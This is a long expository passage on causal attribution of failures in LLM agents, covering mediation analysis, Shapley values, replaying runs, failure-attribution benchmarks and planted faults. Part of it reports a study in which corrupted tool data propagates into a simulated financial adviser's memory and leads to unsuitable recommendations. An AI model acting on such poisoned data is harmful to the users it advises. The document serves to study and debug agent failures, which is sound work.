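The tool's error can cause Thursday's leak in two ways. The assistant may look up the address again and get the same wrong answer, or it may rely on its note. To tell these apart, the engineers could save the notes from one set of runs and load them into another, then test 1,000 emails in each of four settings. The failure rates below are invented.

| Contacts tool on Thursday | Notes | Notation | Failure rate |
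|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Saved with a correct tool | F(0, M₀) | 20% |
| Wrong | Saved with a correct tool | F(1, M₀) | 32% |
| Correct | Saved with a faulty tool | F(0, M₁) | 28% |
| Wrong | Saved with a faulty tool | F(1, M₁) | 36% |

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines four effects that differ in what changes and what stays fixed.

| Effect | What changes | What stays fixed | In the example |
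|---|---|---|---|
| Total | The tool, and the notes that result from it | Everything else | 36 − 20 = 16 points |
| Natural direct | The tool on Thursday | Each run's notes, as they would be with a correct tool | 32 − 20 = 12 points |
| Natural indirect | The notes, as they would be with a faulty tool | The tool on Thursday, which is correct | 28 − 20 = 8 points |
| Controlled direct | The tool on Thursday | The notes, with the same chosen contents in every run | Depends on the contents |

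Natural and controlled direct effects can differ. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because it is measured with aspirin held at the untreated level, which is none. But if the patient takes aspirin with or without the drug, the drug has a controlled direct effect. In the office example, deleting every address from the notes would force the assistant to use the tool each time, so the controlled direct effect would probably exceed 12 points.

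The direct and indirect effects in the table add up to 20 points, but the total effect is 16, because some emails leak if either the tool or the note is wrong, and both effects include them. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) avoids this by measuring the indirect effect with the tool already faulty. That gives 36 − 32 = 4 points, and the effects then add up correctly to 12 + 4 = 16. But the engineers could instead measure the direct effect with the notes already wrong, which splits the total into 8 + 8. Memory's part of the 16 points is either 4 or 8, depending on which path they measure first.

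Each comparison is still useful for estimating the effect of a single fix. If the office checked every address before saving it but left the tool uncorrected, the failure rate would fall from 36% to 32%. If it corrected the tool but left the old notes in place, the rate would fall to 28%, still 8 points above the rate without the error.

Natural effects are hard to measure in people because researchers would need to know how the same person behaves with and without treatment. Engineers can run an agent twice and copy its memory from one run to the other. Two runs with a correct tool may produce different notes, so engineers should repeat the test with memory saved from several runs.

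They also have to decide which paths count as direct. If the assistant copied the wrong address into a calendar entry on Tuesday, a leak through that entry would bypass the notes but still not come straight from the tool. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) shows that such an intermediate step can leave the natural direct effect undefined, because it is unclear whether the direct effect starts before or after that step.

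### False data in a financial adviser's memory

*AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026) studied both paths in a simulated financial adviser. The agent read market data and news through tools and recommended stocks from a list of ten. Its memory held the user's risk tolerance, goals and constraints, along with the latest recommendations. The researchers replayed 23-step dialogues with ten users on each of seven base models, using both clean and corrupted tool data. They counted a violation whenever the agent recommended at least one stock too risky for the user's stated tolerance.

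One dialogue shows how false data can pass through memory. The user began with a low risk tolerance. By the third step of the corrupted session, the agent had noticed the risky stocks among its own earlier recommendations, concluded that the user accepted more risk, and changed the stored tolerance to moderate. In the clean session, it made that change only at step 12. By then the tolerance stored in the corrupted session was already high, and the two sessions differed until the end.

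To measure the two paths separately, Wu and colleagues ran a further test on Claude Sonnet 4.6. At every step, they set the agent's memory to a copy from either the clean or the corrupted session. They also measured drift, which is 0 when the recommended list matches the clean session's and rises towards 1 as the lists diverge.

| Tool data | Memory | Share of turns with a violation | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
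| Clean | Clean | 0.783 | 0 |
| Corrupted | Clean | 0.948 | 0.314 |
| Clean | Corrupted | 0.830 | 0.186 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 0.926 | 0.384 |

The direct path alone produced slightly more violations than both paths together, so the rates for the direct path and memory cannot be shares of a whole. The difference is only about 5 turns out of 230 and could easily be chance. The rates also include violations unrelated to the corrupted data. Memory alone reached 90% of the full violation rate, but the clean session reached 85% of it. After subtracting the clean rate, the direct path added 16.5 percentage points, memory added 4.7, and both together added 14.3. These figures support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the violations came mainly from the direct path, at least for this model.

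The direct path alone reproduced 82% of the full drift and memory alone 49%, which sum to 131%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the effects of the two paths overlap, with an interaction of −0.116. But this calculation assumes that drift would be zero without corruption. When they ran clean sessions of the same model twice, the recommendations drifted by 0.174 through ordinary variation. Memory alone exceeded that by only 0.012, so most of its 49% may be noise. With 0.174 as the baseline, the interaction becomes +0.058, so the evidence for overlap is weak.

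Violations were common even in clean sessions, occurring in 46% to 78% of turns depending on the model, compared with 65% to 93% in corrupted sessions. Wu and colleagues give several reasons for the violations in clean sessions. The agent had few safe choices among only ten stocks, a single unsuitable stock made the whole turn a violation, and some users chose riskier stocks than their stated tolerance suggested. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 93% of turns in corrupted sessions had a violation, but corruption accounts for about 15% of those violations.

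For the other six models, the researchers measured how far the recommendations still differed on turns where the clean and corrupted sessions happened to have the same memory. They did not set the memory themselves, and they caution that this is not an intervention because such turns may be unusual in other ways. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, the corrupted data changed the riskiness of the recommendations more on these turns than on others. One model had the same memory in both sessions on only 15 of its 230 turns.

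### Agents that inherit their own mistakes

A programming agent's earlier code changes can carry errors forward, as memory can. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 chains of related bugs, 304 bugs in all, from 54 Python projects. For each bug, agents started either from code with the developers' fixes for the earlier bugs in the chain or from code left by their own attempts at those bugs. Across seven models and three ways of managing the conversation, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when starting from the developers' fixes and 36.5% when starting from their own attempts.

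The results for GPT-5.5 on chains of three bugs show where the difference arose.

| Bug | Fixed from corrected code | Fixed from inherited code |
|---|---|---|
| First | 61.2% | 62.5% |
| Second | 70.4% | 40.5% |
| Third | 75.9% | 28.2% |

The first bug serves as a check because the code is the same in both conditions. The third bug was the easiest to fix from corrected code but the hardest from inherited code. A tester who attributed each failure to the bug where it appeared would miss the earlier fixes that helped cause it.

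Jin and colleagues also let the agents keep their conversation history from one bug to the next. This raised the average only to 36.9%, although GPT-5.5 improved from 42.2% to 46.8%. Most agents evidently could not use that history to make up for the state of the code. In the failures that the researchers could trace to one shared file, agents had left out a necessary change about nine times as often as they had made an unnecessary one.

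In the agents that kept their full history within each bug, Jin and colleagues classified 318 of 663 later failures (48%) as chain errors, meaning that the agent had fixed the same bug when it started from corrected code. This count includes some chance failures and does not subtract the reverse cases, so the drop from 58.9% to 36.5% is a better measure. Agents could not have avoided all of that drop, because some later tests depend on details of the developers' fixes that the earlier bug reports did not mention.

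### Repairing one step of a search

An early error does not always reach the final answer. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, tested agents that answer questions by searching in several steps. They changed one fact in the text retrieved at a chosen step and let the agent continue. The agent still answered correctly in 71% of cases when the change was at step 1, 70% at step 2 and 27% at step 3.

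Pothuru and colleagues compared ways of finding the faulty step in failed runs. Two of the methods repaired one step at a time, starting with the earliest, until the answer was right. One kept all the other steps as they were, which is similar to measuring a direct effect. The other let the agent redo the later steps, which is closer to measuring a total effect.

| Location of the fault | Failed runs | Found with later steps kept | Found with later steps redone |
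|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 91 | 88% | 92% |
| Step 2 | 51 | 59% | 14% |

Rerunning the later steps probably located faults at step 2 poorly because repairing step 1 also made the agent search again at step 2. The researchers had changed the text only in the recorded run, so the new search could find the correct version. If it did, the answer would be right and the method would wrongly identify step 1 as the source. Rerunning the later steps without repairing anything would show how often a new attempt succeeds by itself, but the study did not include this control.

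Keeping the later steps has a different weakness. If the agent has already used a wrong fact to choose its next search, correcting the first step leaves the results of that search in place. The answer may then stay wrong, in which case the method moves on to a later step.

Neither method tested step 3, because each stopped after two repairs. Both also required the correct answer. A language model given the correct answer and the record of the run found 49% of the faults at step 2, which is not clearly worse than the 59% found by the better repair method.

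### Removing causes in order

Epidemiologists also study causes that affect one another, such as a poor diet that raises blood pressure. In 1995 Eide and Gefeller introduced sequential attributable fractions, which measure how much disease disappears as risk factors are removed one after another. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, give them a causal definition. For an agent with the full set of components N, from which the engineers have already removed the set S, the fraction for component j is

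[v(N without S) − v(N without S and j)] / v(N)

The original table for the office assistant gives the following fractions.

| Order of removal | Memory | Retrieval | Tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, tools, retrieval | 75% | 5% | 10% | 90% |
| Tools, memory, retrieval | 15% | 5% | 70% | 90% |
| Retrieval, memory, tools | 55% | 30% | 5% | 90% |
| Average of all six orders | 40% | 15% | 35% | 90% |

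The fractions in each order sum to 90% because 10% of the failures remain when all three components are off. The last row gives the average attributable fractions, which here are the Shapley values divided by the full failure rate of 20%.

Eide and Gefeller suggested removing the factor with the largest individual fraction first. In their example of chronic cough, which Mason and Tu describe, smoking accounts for 41.2% of cases, and smoking and workplace dust together account for 51.2%. If smoking is removed first, dust accounts for the other 10.0 percentage points. This order is a convention and does not imply that smoking causes exposure to dust.

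Mason and Tu argue for following the causal order instead. Smoking during pregnancy can lead to low birth weight, and both can raise the risk of intellectual disability in the child. They count the whole effect of smoking, including the part that passes through birth weight, but only the part of low birth weight's effect that smoking does not explain. They also report interactions separately. In one invented example, the earlier factor accounts for 14.3% of cases, the later one for 29.1% and their interaction for 6.6%.

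Averaging over every order can account for causal paths if the calculation lets the removal of one factor change the others. Ferguson and colleagues compared calculations with and without these changes, using data on ten risk factors for stroke. Including the changes raised the average fraction for physical inactivity from 16.5% to 19.5% and lowered the one for high blood pressure from 23.8% to 23.0%. The total was 88.6% in both cases. These figures depend on an assumed causal diagram, and the researchers warn that some of its arrows may point the wrong way, since people may, for example, drink less after a heart diagnosis.

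Engineers can make the same mistake when they freeze an agent's memory to make runs easier to compare. In the contacts example, correcting the tool lowers the failure rate by 16 points if the assistant then writes its notes again, but by only 8 if it keeps the notes it saved with the faulty tool.

### When a known order justifies unequal shares

The ordinary Shapley value gives every order of the inputs the same weight. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) drops the symmetry axiom so that some orders can have more weight than others. The shares still sum to the total. Researchers can emphasise root causes by using only the orders in which known causes come before their effects, or emphasise immediate causes by reversing those orders. They don't need a complete causal diagram, because inputs without a known order can still appear in any position.

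Frye and colleagues applied asymmetric Shapley values to a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before eight other inputs, including education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict several later inputs.

In the contacts example, there are 16 points to divide between the tool's wrong answer on Thursday and the wrong notes.

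| Method | Tool | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley value | 10 | 6 |
| Notes first | 8 | 8 |
| Tool first, with the notes kept correct | 12 | 4 |
| Tool first, with the notes changing as a result | 16 | 0 |

The last two rows use the same order but differ in what happens to the notes when only the tool is faulty. Frye and colleagues' method is closer to the last row, because it fills in unknown inputs with values that usually accompany the known ones. Those values come from correlations, which may be due to confounding. *shapr* (2025) describes software that also offers causal Shapley values, but users must specify a causal order and which groups of inputs are confounded.

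Attributing all 16 points to the tool is reasonable if the office wants to know where the error began. All the wrong notes came from the tool, and correcting it from the start would have prevented all these extra failures. This attribution is harder to defend if memory was supposed to check addresses before saving them, because memory then failed too. In either case, an equal split is hard to justify on causal grounds.

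Any extra risk that two components produce only together goes to the one added later, so placing a component first does not always give it a larger share. Engineers who want to attribute more to the source of an error therefore have to count its effects on later components towards its share, as in the last row of the contacts table.

In many agents, memory and tools affect each other. The assistant's notes influence which tools it calls, and the results go back into its notes. Neither component always comes first, but the engineers can still put the events in a particular leak in order. Here, Monday's lookup came before the note, which came before Thursday's email. That order can justify an unequal split of blame for this leak, but not for every leak that involves memory and tools.

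## Finding what caused a single failed run

Engineers need a transcript to put the events of a failed run in order. The transcript records every message, tool call and result. Usually a person or a language model then reads it and names the step where the run went wrong.

### Reading the transcript

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested how well language models identify the agent and step that caused a run to fail. Their data set, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 teams of agents. For each failure, three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step at which replacing the wrong action with a correct one would have made the run succeed. The experts judged this by reading, without rerunning anything. The labelling took them 84 hours, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.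 The best automatic method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

Accuracy has risen since then. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentScope, which turns a transcript into a graph of reasoning and actions. A language model checks the graph for ten kinds of failure, such as an action that does not match the plan before it, and then picks the one that contributed most to the run's failure. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked newer models to find the faulty step. The table shows how often each method picked the exact step labelled as faulty. The ranges cover tests with and without access to the correct answer to the original task.

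| Method | Automatically generated teams | Hand-built team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading step by step | 15–23% | 16–17% |
| GPT-4o with AgentScope | 29–32% | 22–26% |
| GPT-5.1, reading step by step | 25–26% | 21–24% |
| GPT-5.1 with AgentScope | 25% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 52% | 36% |
| Opus 4.8, asked directly | 46% | 39% |

AgentScope helped GPT-4o, but GPT-5.1 did about as well without it. Bi and colleagues also report 77.78% accuracy when any answer within three steps of the label counts as correct. Runs by the generated teams average nine steps, so that margin can cover most of a run. The scores for the newer models are consistent with test sets of just 63 and 28 runs, which are too small for minor differences in scores to be meaningful.

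Zheng and colleagues also studied the internal activations of seven open models with up to 7 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes these activations as input, to identify the step labelled as faulty. For Qwen 7B on the generated teams, the probe was right 47.6% of the time, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode more about the faulty step than their answers show. When they strengthened the connection between the parts of Qwen 7B that attend to the faulty step and the parts that produce the answer, the accuracy of its answers rose to 30.2%.

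The comparison gives the probe an advantage, because the probe was trained on labelled runs and the prompted model was not. The probe may have learned the labellers' habits, such as a preference for certain positions in the transcript. Training a probe only on each step's position would show how much this matters.

All these scores measure agreement with labels that may be wrong. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of the 14, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own possible mistake. GPT-5 matched 53% of the clear labels but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

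### Changing one thing and continuing the run

Replay can test a label directly, though it usually requires continuing the run many times from the chosen step. *Causal Agent Replay* describes five changes that engineers can make at that step. The table applies them to a leak in which the office assistant tells the plumber that the man upstairs owes rent.

| Change | In this leak | Component it can test |
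|---|---|---|
| Redraw the decision | The model writes the message again from the same text | None in particular; it shows how much depended on chance |
| Force an action | The assistant asks a clerk before writing to the plumber | The base model's choice, or a rule in the control code |
| Replace a tool result | The document search returns a lease without payment records | Retrieval or another tool |
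| Edit the history | The note about the rent disappears from the text the model sees | Memory, or the control code that selects the text |
| Swap the model | Another model takes over from this step | The base model |

Several components can contribute to one faulty step, so finding the step doesn't identify the faulty component. Someone reading the transcript would probably pick the step where the assistant wrote the message. The base model generated the wording, but memory supplied the fact and the control code sent the message without checking it. Replacing the message with a harmless one would prevent the leak whichever component was at fault. To tell them apart, the engineers have to change what one component contributes and leave the others alone.

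Ma and colleagues met this problem with DoVer, their method for rewriting the plan or an instruction at a suspect step and rerunning the agents from there. In some failed web searches, better instructions did not help because the browsing agent had no tool for jumping to the bottom of a page and could not process PDFs. Labeling the step where the agent scrolled too little would not have revealed the missing tool. After the researchers added the tool and improved the PDF handling, DoVer's edits could solve three of these cases.

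### The last step at which the run could be saved

Redrawing an early decision can make it look important when it wasn't, because the agent then makes all its later decisions again too. Say the assistant searches its notes, writes the message and then sends it, and that it mentions the rent in 30% of messages regardless of how it worded the search. If the engineers redraw the message, 70% of continuations avoid the leak. If they redraw the search, the assistant also writes a new message, so 70% again avoid the leak, and the search looks as important as the message even though it made no difference.

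*Causal Agent Replay* therefore selects the latest step at which redrawing still has a clear effect, meaning one whose confidence interval excludes zero. In this example, that step is writing the message, because redrawing the later decision to send it can't change the text.

This rule finds the last good chance to save the run, which may come long after the error that put it at risk. If a careless search had made the leak likely but not certain, the rule would still select the message. The answer can also change with the number of continuations. If 1% of runs recover when the engineers redraw the sending step, they will probably miss the effect with 20 continuations and detect it with 1,000. Detecting it would move the answer one step later.

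Some failures need mistakes at two steps, and for these *Causal Agent Replay* uses Shapley values. A step is "on" when the agent keeps its recorded action and "off" when it chooses again. One test used a synthetic process with three steps, which failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. If each of those goes wrong with probability q when redrawn, keeping both recorded mistakes raises the probability of failure from q² to 1. The true total to divide was 0.91, so q is 0.3 and each step's exact share is

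[(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] / 2 = 0.455

The estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45 for two of the steps and about zero for the third, and they summed to 0.909 before rounding. Redrawing one step at a time would instead give 0.70 for the later of the two steps and 0.91 for the earlier one, because redrawing the earlier step also changes the later one. Those two figures total 1.61.

The test confirms that the calculation gives the right answer in cases where that answer is known. *Causal Agent Replay* reports such tests only for synthetic processes, so the method's accuracy on real agents is unknown.

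### Testing labels on programming agents

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) used replay to check labels on real tasks. They took 47 failed runs of a programming agent and restarted the agent from many points in each run to estimate its chance of success from each point. Four language models had read the same transcripts and named the first mistake.

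Shen and colleagues tested 95 labelled steps, and the measured chance of success did not fall at 64 of them. They often used only 16 continuations on each side of a step, too few to detect a small drop reliably. But the drop was 0.2 or more at only 4 steps, so the labels rarely marked a point where the agent lost much of its chance of success. A person who labelled some of the runs did not clearly do better, since the chance did not fall at 5 of the 10 steps tested from that person's labels.

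The largest drop usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In one run, the agent's search for a file led it to the wrong part of the program, and its successes fell from 9 of 32 continuations to none of 32. Only 7 of the judges' 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. Another 67 pointed to an earlier step and 88 to a later one, while 26 found no mistake. The two newest judges also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs.

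This disagreement arises partly because many failures have no single decisive step. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually, and no step accounted for half of the loss. Even Shen and colleagues' full procedure identified the exact step in only 28% of simulated repetitions. They had more success determining when to abandon a run and start again. They estimate that restarting when a fresh attempt was more likely to succeed would raise the success rate on these tasks from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the steps the judges labeled would lower it by 3 to 8 points.

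Other runs are likely to fail from the beginning. Shen and colleagues' agent never solved 28 of their 150 tasks in eight attempts, and those tasks account for more than half of its failures. In *Before the Fall*, which tested smaller tool-using agents, 5 of 25 failed runs were already failing at the start, 13 started failing later and 7 gave unstable results. If an agent nearly always fails a task, redrawing its decisions won't locate the cause, so engineers have to change a component instead, for example by swapping the model or adding a tool.

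### Comparing a repair with an unedited rerun

A repaired run may succeed only by chance. To measure the effect of the note about the rent, the engineers could restore the run to just before the message and continue it 100 times with the note and 100 times without it. If 30 continuations leak with the note and 2 without it, the note adds 28 percentage points to the risk at that step. Treating the one recorded leak as a 100% leak rate would overstate the increase as 98 points. Because the run's earlier events stay fixed, this test can provide better evidence about the probability of necessity for this leak than failure rates across many emails can.

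*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this comparison to test 13 language models. Each model read 62 failed runs of simulated back-office agents and proposed one replacement action for each. Canale and Soulis continued each run five times with the replacement and five times with the agent's original action at the same step, then subtracted the original action's success rate from the replacement's. The best model's replacements raised success by 51.3 points, although none of the differences between models was statistically clear. When the researchers continued runs from a random step without changing anything, 27.7% of continuations succeeded. They had excluded runs that often recovered when restarted from one early point, so ordinary failed runs could recover by luck even more often.

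One of the 62 runs failed because of a missing or incomplete email to a customer. Rewriting the email at step 43 made all five continuations succeed, compared with one of five for the original action. Looking up an order at step 34 raised the number of successes from zero to three of five, while changing a refund at step 42 lowered it from three to zero. Since repairs at two different steps could make the run succeed, a successful repair does not prove that the failure began at that step.

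DoVer turned failure into success in 18% of the attempts it edited in Who&When tasks, 28% in a set of easier tasks and 49% in mathematics problems. Two other methods that Ma and colleagues tested, which reconsider the answer only at the end of a run, fixed none of 26 cases. Ma and colleagues did not subtract how often reruns from the same steps succeed without edits, so luck may explain part of DoVer's results.

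*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of each repair to revise the diagnosis. On four sets of tests, it located errors more accurately than other methods using the same judge model. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the experiments included placebo repairs and repairs at the wrong step, which help to separate the effect of a correct diagnosis from the general effect of interrupting the agent.

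### Changing only the history

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who attributes a failure to something in an agent's history should rerun the same agent from the same restored state, changing only that part of the history. Several methods define a cause this way but have a language model read the transcript and guess what would have happened. That guess can be wrong, since one study they cite found that failures to check work were also frequent in successful runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would accept a cheaper method if its makers had first tested it against real continuations.

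They describe four ways to alter the history. The table applies them to the old email address that the office assistant saved in its notes.

| Alteration | In the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Repair an error | Correct the address in the notes | Would the leak still occur without the error? |
| Change the source | Present the same wrong address as coming from the tenant | Does the model treat some sources as more reliable? |
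| Substitute harmless text | Replace the notes with unrelated ones of the same length | Does the amount of text matter, whatever it contains? |
| Insert an error | Add a wrong address to a run that went well | Can the error cause a leak in an otherwise good run? |

The apparent source of a false claim can strongly affect whether a model corrects it. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, researchers gave models identical false claims, presented either as the model's own reasoning or as coming from a user, a tool or memory. Changing the source raised the rate at which models openly corrected the claims by 23 to 93 percentage points. An engineer who only repaired the wrong address would learn that the error mattered, but not that the assistant might have questioned the address if it had come from a different source.

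Editing the history does not undo what the agent has already done. If the assistant had copied the wrong address into the calendar, correcting its notes would leave it with correct notes and a wrong calendar entry, a combination that might never occur in practice. To measure the total effect of the error, the engineers would have to restart the run from a point before the error.

### Checking the restored run

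These comparisons also depend on restoring the original situation correctly. Engineers often check this with a hash, a short code calculated from the saved data. If two snapshots have the same hash, their saved data are almost certainly identical, but the snapshots may still have left something out.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed script chose the actions, so no language model could add variation. They saved snapshots at 24 points and ran five restored copies of each forward. The copies had identical hashes and matched one another in all 24 cases. But they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time.

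The program used a stream of random numbers to decide when a tool would fail, but the snapshot did not record the run's position in that stream. The copies all resumed from the same wrong position, so they had identical tool failures, which did not always match those in the original run. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also restored the position, all 24 cases matched the original at both failure rates. Rebuilding the state by repeating the recorded actions from the start worked equally well.

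At least one unedited copy therefore has to match the original run, since agreement between copies is not enough. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no measurement in DoVer, REFLECT or *Causal Agent Replay* of how often unedited copies do match it. Shen and colleagues did check the recorded part of each run, by repeating its commands and discarding the run if any result differed. This left 70 of 94 runs, and the discarded runs may have failed for different reasons than the ones they kept.

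In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test, the mismatches never changed the final grade because the script retried each failed tool until it worked, so a tester who compared only final grades would have missed them. The test does not show whether such mismatches would change a language model's behaviour. Engineers who only want a failure rate don't need every continuation to repeat the original exactly, as long as each one faces the same chances. However, copies that share a random stream may all meet the same tool failure, so a hundred of them could provide little more information than one.

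### When replay is impractical

Some actions cannot be repeated safely. Replaying the office assistant's leak with its real tools could send the plumber the man's private details again. *Causal Agent Replay* excludes tools with real side effects and uses simulated ones. The engineers could do the same with a dummy mail server, but it would have to respond as the real one did, or the rest of the replay would no longer test the same situation.

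Another difficulty is that hosted models can answer the same request differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a hosted model, and the responses differed in all four pairs they could compare. A model on a system they controlled repeated all 34 calls exactly. *Causal Agent Replay* explains that rounding differences and the way providers group requests can change a hosted model's output even at its least random setting. For such models, engineers have to compare the results of many continuations instead of single runs.

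That can take hundreds of continuations per failed run. Shen and colleagues used an average of 331, including about 55 to test the judges' labels. In their simulations, a shorter procedure needed only 147 but found the exact step 16% of the time instead of 28%.

A narrower question can require far fewer continuations. If removing the note about the rent lowers the risk of a leak from 30% to 2%, the engineers would need about 25 continuations with the note and 25 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If the risk fell only to 20%, they would need about 290 of each.

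## Testing and reporting an attribution

Engineers can use replay to check the label on one failed run. To test an attribution method, they can insert faults and see whether the method correctly attributes the resulting failures.

### Planting a known fault

The engineers at the letting office could plant an invented bank account number in the assistant and count only the leaks that contain it, so that ordinary leaks don't affect the result. Suppose the planted fault is active on 100 of the 1,000 emails, chosen at random, and leaks the number whenever its conditions are met. A correct method would give these results, in percentage points.

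| Planted fault | Leave-one-out, memory | Leave-one-out, tools | Interaction | Shapley, memory | Shapley, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool adds the number to messages | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Memory holds the number, and a tool forwards the notes to a stranger | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Memory and a tool each add the number to messages | 0 | 0 | −10 | 5 | 5 |

The third fault is the hardest test, because removing one component at a time misses it completely.

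The engineers should also test the method on cases where there is nothing to find. They could add a component that does nothing and switch it on and off. Its measured effect on ordinary leaks should be zero within the margin of error. Some judges in Shen and colleagues' study failed this kind of test by reporting mistakes in successful runs.

A tester who plants a fault in a replayed run might blame it for a failure that the replay itself caused. *VERSE* (2026), a study of programming agents, therefore replays each successful run once without changes and inserts a fault only if the run still succeeds. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) plants faults such as slow tools and misrouted messages. It removes any labels that would give the fault away and compares each faulty run with a fault-free run on the same input to confirm that the fault left a trace.

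### The agent's decisions or the infrastructure

In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma (2026) planted faults in a simulated payment business. In each episode, an agent handles one order using four systems, including a payment processor and a bank feed. Messages to these systems can arrive late, twice, out of order or not at all. The agents are fixed programs without a language model, so Sharma could repair one message, replay the episode and know that nothing else had changed.

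Sharma planted causes by starting with orders that the agent handled without losing money, inserting faults, and checking that the agent then lost money. In another 180 episodes, the agent lost money although no fault did any harm. Sharma also added harmless faults as distractors. In an earlier version without them, always choosing the earliest message as the cause gave the right answer every time. The table shows how often each method identified the true cause.

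| Method | One fault (169 episodes) | Two faults needed together (126) | Either fault enough (70) | Agent at fault (180) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame the earliest late or missing message | 7% | 13% | 53% | 0% |
| Change the agent's actions one at a time | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Repair messages one at a time | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Find the smallest set of repairs that removes the loss | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
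| Shapley values | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The method that changes only the agent's actions cannot identify a message as the cause, so it attributed $114,383.40 of infrastructure losses to the agent. In one unplanted episode, a dropped settlement message and a reordered bank feed together caused a $28 loss. The method attributed this loss to the agent's failure to ship the goods at the first step, when the agent had no evidence that the customer had paid. Sharma modelled the method loosely on *Causal Agent Replay*, which can also replace a tool result, so the method's scores of zero do not apply to that paper.

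Finding the smallest set of repairs took 2.3 replays per episode, compared with 280.1 for Shapley values. The first method is enough for a developer who only wants to know what to fix.

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look. The simulator gave the methods a complete list of the faults in each episode, which engineers rarely have for a real failure. The episodes where the agent was at fault were also easy, since a rule that always blamed the agent's last action scored 100% on them. These episodes apparently test whether a method blames the agent, but not whether it finds the decision that caused the failure.

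Sharma also divides each loss into three parts:

infrastructure = agent's loss with faults − agent's loss without faults

decisions = agent's loss without faults − best program's loss without faults

remainder = best program's loss without faults

The best program is the strongest one in the benchmark that has no inside information. For an agent that works in a simple loop, the average loss was about $134, of which $80 was attributed to infrastructure, $23 to decisions and $31 to the remainder. These parts always sum to the loss, but their sizes depend on the order of the comparisons. The best program lost the same $31 on average with the faults in place, so if Sharma had replaced the agent with it first and repaired the messages second, decisions would have accounted for $103 and infrastructure for nothing. Repairing the messages alone would save $80 and replacing the agent alone would save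 $103, but these are mostly the same losses.

### Who&When Pro

*Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) provides 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks, each labelled with the cause of failure. To make each one, the researchers replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserted one error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, and let the agent continue.

The *Who&When Pro* labels are therefore based on an intervention, while the experts who labeled the original *Who&When* only read transcripts. The *Pro* labels also depend on accurate replay. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that *Who&When Pro* used stored tool results and checked its browser replays, but they found no measurement of how often the replayed runs matched the originals.

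*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on both collections. The paper's own method trains a small network on a language model's internal activations. The table shows how often each method picked the labelled step.

| Method | Who&When Pro, text runs | Who&When, generated teams | Who&When, hand-built team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | 26% | 16% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole transcript at once | 33% | 27% | 18% |
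| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 64% | 32% | 19% |
| ReCast | 91% | 45% | 33% |

Part of ReCast's advantage on Who&When Pro comes from training on other runs in the same collection, whereas for the original Who&When it trained on a separate data set. GPT-5.6 Luna had no such training, yet its step-by-step score was also far higher on Who&When Pro than on the original. The random scores suggest that Who&When Pro's runs offer fewer steps to choose from, which explains some of the gap.

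Finding the step is also easier than explaining the error. *RecordRoute* (2026), another trained method, picked the right step in 88.5% of runs but correctly named all three of the step, the agent and the kind of error in only 63.7%.

### Whether inserted errors resemble natural ones

Inserted errors can be easy to find for reasons unrelated to the failure. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier on word frequencies and gave it one step's reasoning at a time, so it could not compare steps. It still found the inserted error in all 311 runs of a text-game agent from Who&When Pro and in 95% of 3,276 runs of another agent. GPT-4.1, given the whole transcript, found 59% of the errors in the text-game runs.

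Another clue in the text-game runs was that the agent's recorded reasoning stopped after the inserted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Small language models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored almost 100%. When the researchers left the error in place and added plausible reasoning after it, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, fell by at most 9 points.

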